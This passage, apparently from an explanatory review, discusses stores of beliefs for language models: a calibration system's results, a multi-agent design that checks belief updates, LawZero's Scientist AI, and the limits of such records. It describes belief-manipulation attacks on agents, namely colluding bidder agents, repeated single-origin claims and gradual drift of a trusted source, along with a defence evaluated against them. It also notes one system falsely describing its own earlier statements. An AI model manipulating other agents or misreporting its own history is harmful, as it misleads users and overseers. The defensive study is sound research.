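| Always asserts | 8.7% |
| Uses confidence but ignores sources | 3.1% |
| Uses confidence and sources | 1.8% |

The full system answered 83.3 percent of the questions, down from 92.5 percent, and the share of its answers that were right rose from 90.6 percent to 92.4 percent. Most of the fall in confident falsehoods came from declining to answer when confidence was low, which doesn't require a belief store. The sources contributed 1.2 points, less than the 2 points Cochinescu had set in advance as worthwhile. The answers the system hedged lightly were right 96.8 percent of the time, so the sources also made it too cautious in places.

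The system failed four of its seven planned checks. In an analysis added after those results were in, Cochinescu found that correct answers tended to sound less certain than wrong ones when token probabilities alone controlled the wording (AUROC 0.41). When agreement between repeated answers controlled the wording, the AUROC was 0.66. The test covered sixty facts, which is too few to establish either figure firmly.

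Revision worked partly as intended. When a correction contradicted a stored belief, the system accepted 12 of 27 true corrections and 19 of 131 false ones. The difference depends mostly on whether the document collection covers the country. When the store had no entry for a country, the system accepted every correction, including all 62 false ones. The source label limits the damage, since the system never flatly asserts a claim that came only from a user. However, it introduces such claims with "I believe", so the reader doesn't learn that the source was a user.

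### Updates that spread between agents

Errors in a store matter more when several agents share it, because other agents use one agent's mistake as evidence. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an online auction in which a seller secretly controls a group of bidding agents. A genuine buyer sees many apparently independent bidders and infers that the item is valuable, although there is no new evidence about it.

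In their design, a belief is a stored commitment that rests on evidence and guides what an agent does, whether or not the model believes anything. Each one carries a strength, an uncertainty, its evidence, the reliability of its source and a score for how open it is to manipulation. A language model proposes changes, and the surrounding software checks them before they enter the store. The software traces every piece of evidence back to its origin, so ten messages that repeat one web page count as one source. It then limits how far the strength of a belief can move in one step:

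B = η × Q × (1 − u) × (1 − r).

Q is the quality of the evidence, u is the uncertainty about the claim, r is the pressure in the message (such as urgency or flattery), and η is a scaling constant. With η at 1, good evidence and little pressure (Q = 0.9, u = 0.2, r = 0.1) allow a change of up to 0.65. Weak evidence with heavy pressure (Q = 0.3, u = 0.2, r = 0.7) allows only 0.07, so the software would cut a proposed change of 0.5 to 0.07 or reject it.

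The factor (1 − u) is questionable because it makes the system slowest to learn about the claims it is least sure of. In probability theory, evidence usually changes uncertain beliefs the most.

A limit on each change doesn't stop many small changes from adding up, so the software also compares the total change with all the evidence gathered so far. Li and colleagues tested this in four-round attacks on an agent that used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Some attacks repeated claims from one origin, and others slowly shifted the meaning of a trusted source.

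| Defence | Unsafe updates stored, out of 240 | Legitimate updates blocked, out of 219 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 0 |
| List of trusted sources | 24 | 0 |
| Classifier trained to judge sources | 20 | 10 |
| Belief record without the checks on shared origins and total change | 74 | 0 |
| Full system | 0 | 0 |

The fourth row shows that keeping a record did nothing by itself. All the benefit came from the two checks that used it. The attacks exploited exactly the weaknesses that these checks address, so other attacks might succeed more often. In a simpler test with 400 attacks on an agent's tools and memory, the full system and a plain list of trusted tools each stopped every attack.

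These experiments measured whether bad updates entered the store, but not whether the stored claims were true or whether the agents' later answers agreed with them.

### Scientist AI

The systems described so far add a store to a model that has already learned from ordinary text. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes changing what the model learns from. The design, called Scientist AI, comes from LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

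A step called contextualization sorts the training data before training starts. Direct measurements, program outputs and proved results become factual statements. Almost everything else becomes a record of who said what, where and when. For example, "Kalai was born on 14 October" would become "The conference programme gives Kalai's birthday as 14 October", which is true even if the programme contains a misprint. The original claim becomes a latent variable, a separate statement whose truth the system has to estimate from the evidence.

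The central component, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, it takes the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 and returns 0.05. The Predictor is trained to return the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from the data and a set of starting assumptions.

Suppose that programmes print the right birthday 98 percent of the time, that misprints fall equally on the 364 other dates, and that all dates are equally likely beforehand. If one programme prints 14 October, that date is 98 percent likely to be right. A website that copied the programme doesn't change the probability, because it would show the same date even if the programme were wrong. An equally reliable, independent biography that gives the same date raises the probability above 99.99 percent, because two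 separate misprints would hardly ever agree. Ordinary pretraining doesn't distinguish copies from independent sources, because it rewards a model for predicting the date on every page where it appears.

A second component, the Explainer, proposes intermediate statements that bear on a question, such as the steps of a proof. The Predictor gives each one a probability, and the system averages over them to get an answer. Training penalises inconsistencies among these probabilities, so the averaged answer should match the one the Predictor gives directly. *Latent Coherence* tested frontier models for this agreement because Scientist AI depends on it. Models without the special training varied widely in how well their answers agreed. A reader can also inspect the intermediate statements. Scientist AI isn't strictly a belief store, though, because the Predictor's estimates come from its weights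 and not from a list that someone could edit.

The Predictor could still settle on a falsehood. Bengio and colleagues assume that facts will usually explain the data better than falsehoods because one fact can account for many separate reports, though they say experiments need to confirm this. But a popular misconception can account for many reports too, and Krestnikov's small models learned a consistent false rule about as readily as the correct one. Scientist AI has an advantage over those models because measurements and proofs enter its data as facts and can contradict a misconception. This helps less where there are few measurements, as with a stranger's birthday or much of history.

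The system can also withhold an answer if releasing it would raise the probability of harm too far, for example when someone asks whether a recipe will produce a toxin. It doesn't withhold answers for lack of evidence, since weak evidence is supposed to be reflected in the probability it gives.

Scientist AI is still mostly a theory. The paper of July 2026 sets out requirements for contextualization but no finished algorithm, and its proofs of accuracy apply as data and computing power grow without limit. Even then, they show agreement with the posterior, which can be wrong if the data are poor or the starting assumptions are bad. On 27 July, LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources, which LawZero plans to use to train and evaluate the core components at scale. Bengio and colleagues report no accuracy figures for a trained Predictor to compare with the results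 from the smaller systems.

### What a record can't guarantee

A store of beliefs can be consistent and still wrong. If Macaw had given "a swallow is a fish" a score of 0.9 and "a swallow is a bird" a score of 0.6, the same solver would have kept the first belief and dropped the second, and the store would still have been consistent. The feedback could then have led Macaw to output the claim that swallows have gills.

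Kassner and colleagues saw both kinds of failure. Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but the solver reversed this answer because several weak clues, such as "rats catch mice" and "rats have tails", together outweighed it. In another case, after the earlier mistake "a poodle is not a mammal" was added to the prompt, Macaw no longer answered that a poodle is a dog.

The same model often makes a claim and judges how well it is supported. BeliefBank weights Macaw's claims by Macaw's own confidence in them, and Scientist AI's Predictor scores every step of the argument that leads to its answer. A model that misreads a medical guideline may make the same mistake when asked whether the guideline supports the dose it recommended. Software can independently establish some facts, such as which document the system retrieved or which command an agent ran. These facts show where a claim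 came from but not whether the source supports it, and audits of legal research tools have found citations to sources that don't support the claims.

A record of statements may also differ from what the model represents internally. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes truthfulness (saying what is true) from honesty (saying what one believes). Rewarding true answers in training can still produce a system that is dishonest in situations unlike those it trained on. Bengio and colleagues think making the Predictor reason through explicit statements reduces this risk, but accept that the network could contain beliefs it never states.

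Finally, the text that reaches the user may not match the record. BeliefBank only adds stored beliefs to the prompt, and the model can still contradict them. Cochinescu's system fills in fixed templates, which ties the wording much more closely to the record, but it still sometimes misdescribed its own history. It produced 31 admissions of the form "I was wrong about X, I said u, it is v". Each matched a real change in the log, but in ten cases the system hadn't stated the old value earlier in the conversation. A model that writes free prose would also need to have each claim in its finished answer checked against the record.

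### More convincing or better justified?

Quattrociocchi and colleagues object that search tools and reviewers only make answers look more reliable, and the same objection applies to belief stores. Cochinescu partly agrees, describing the goal as calibrated expression rather than knowledge. When the underlying model is confident and wrong, the system states the error as fluently as it would without a belief store. A reader who has seen the system hedge other answers could reasonably trust this one more and be worse off as a result.

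The reply is that reasons people can check are a large part of justification, at least for philosophers who think a believer must be able to give reasons when asked. On that view, a claim with a traceable source has some justification that a lucky guess lacks, whatever happens inside the network. A reliabilist would ask whether the store makes the system's claims true more often. BeliefBank improved accuracy on questions about animals and plants. Cochinescu's system slightly improved accuracy on capital cities by answering fewer questions.

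The objection's success depends on whether the system's answers depend on the recorded reasons. If a model writes its answer first and the software then attaches a plausible source, deleting the source would not change the answer. In a truth maintenance system, deleting the last reason for a belief removes the belief. An experimenter can tell the two cases apart by removing a source from the store and asking the question again. None of the three tested systems has undergone this test with a strong current model that writes free prose.

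A recorded reason is also useful only if the reader can judge it. Cabitza and Colombo's clinician can reject a dose that doesn't match the guideline, but someone who asks a chatbot about the same drug at home may see the same guideline passage and be unable to tell that it applies only to adults.
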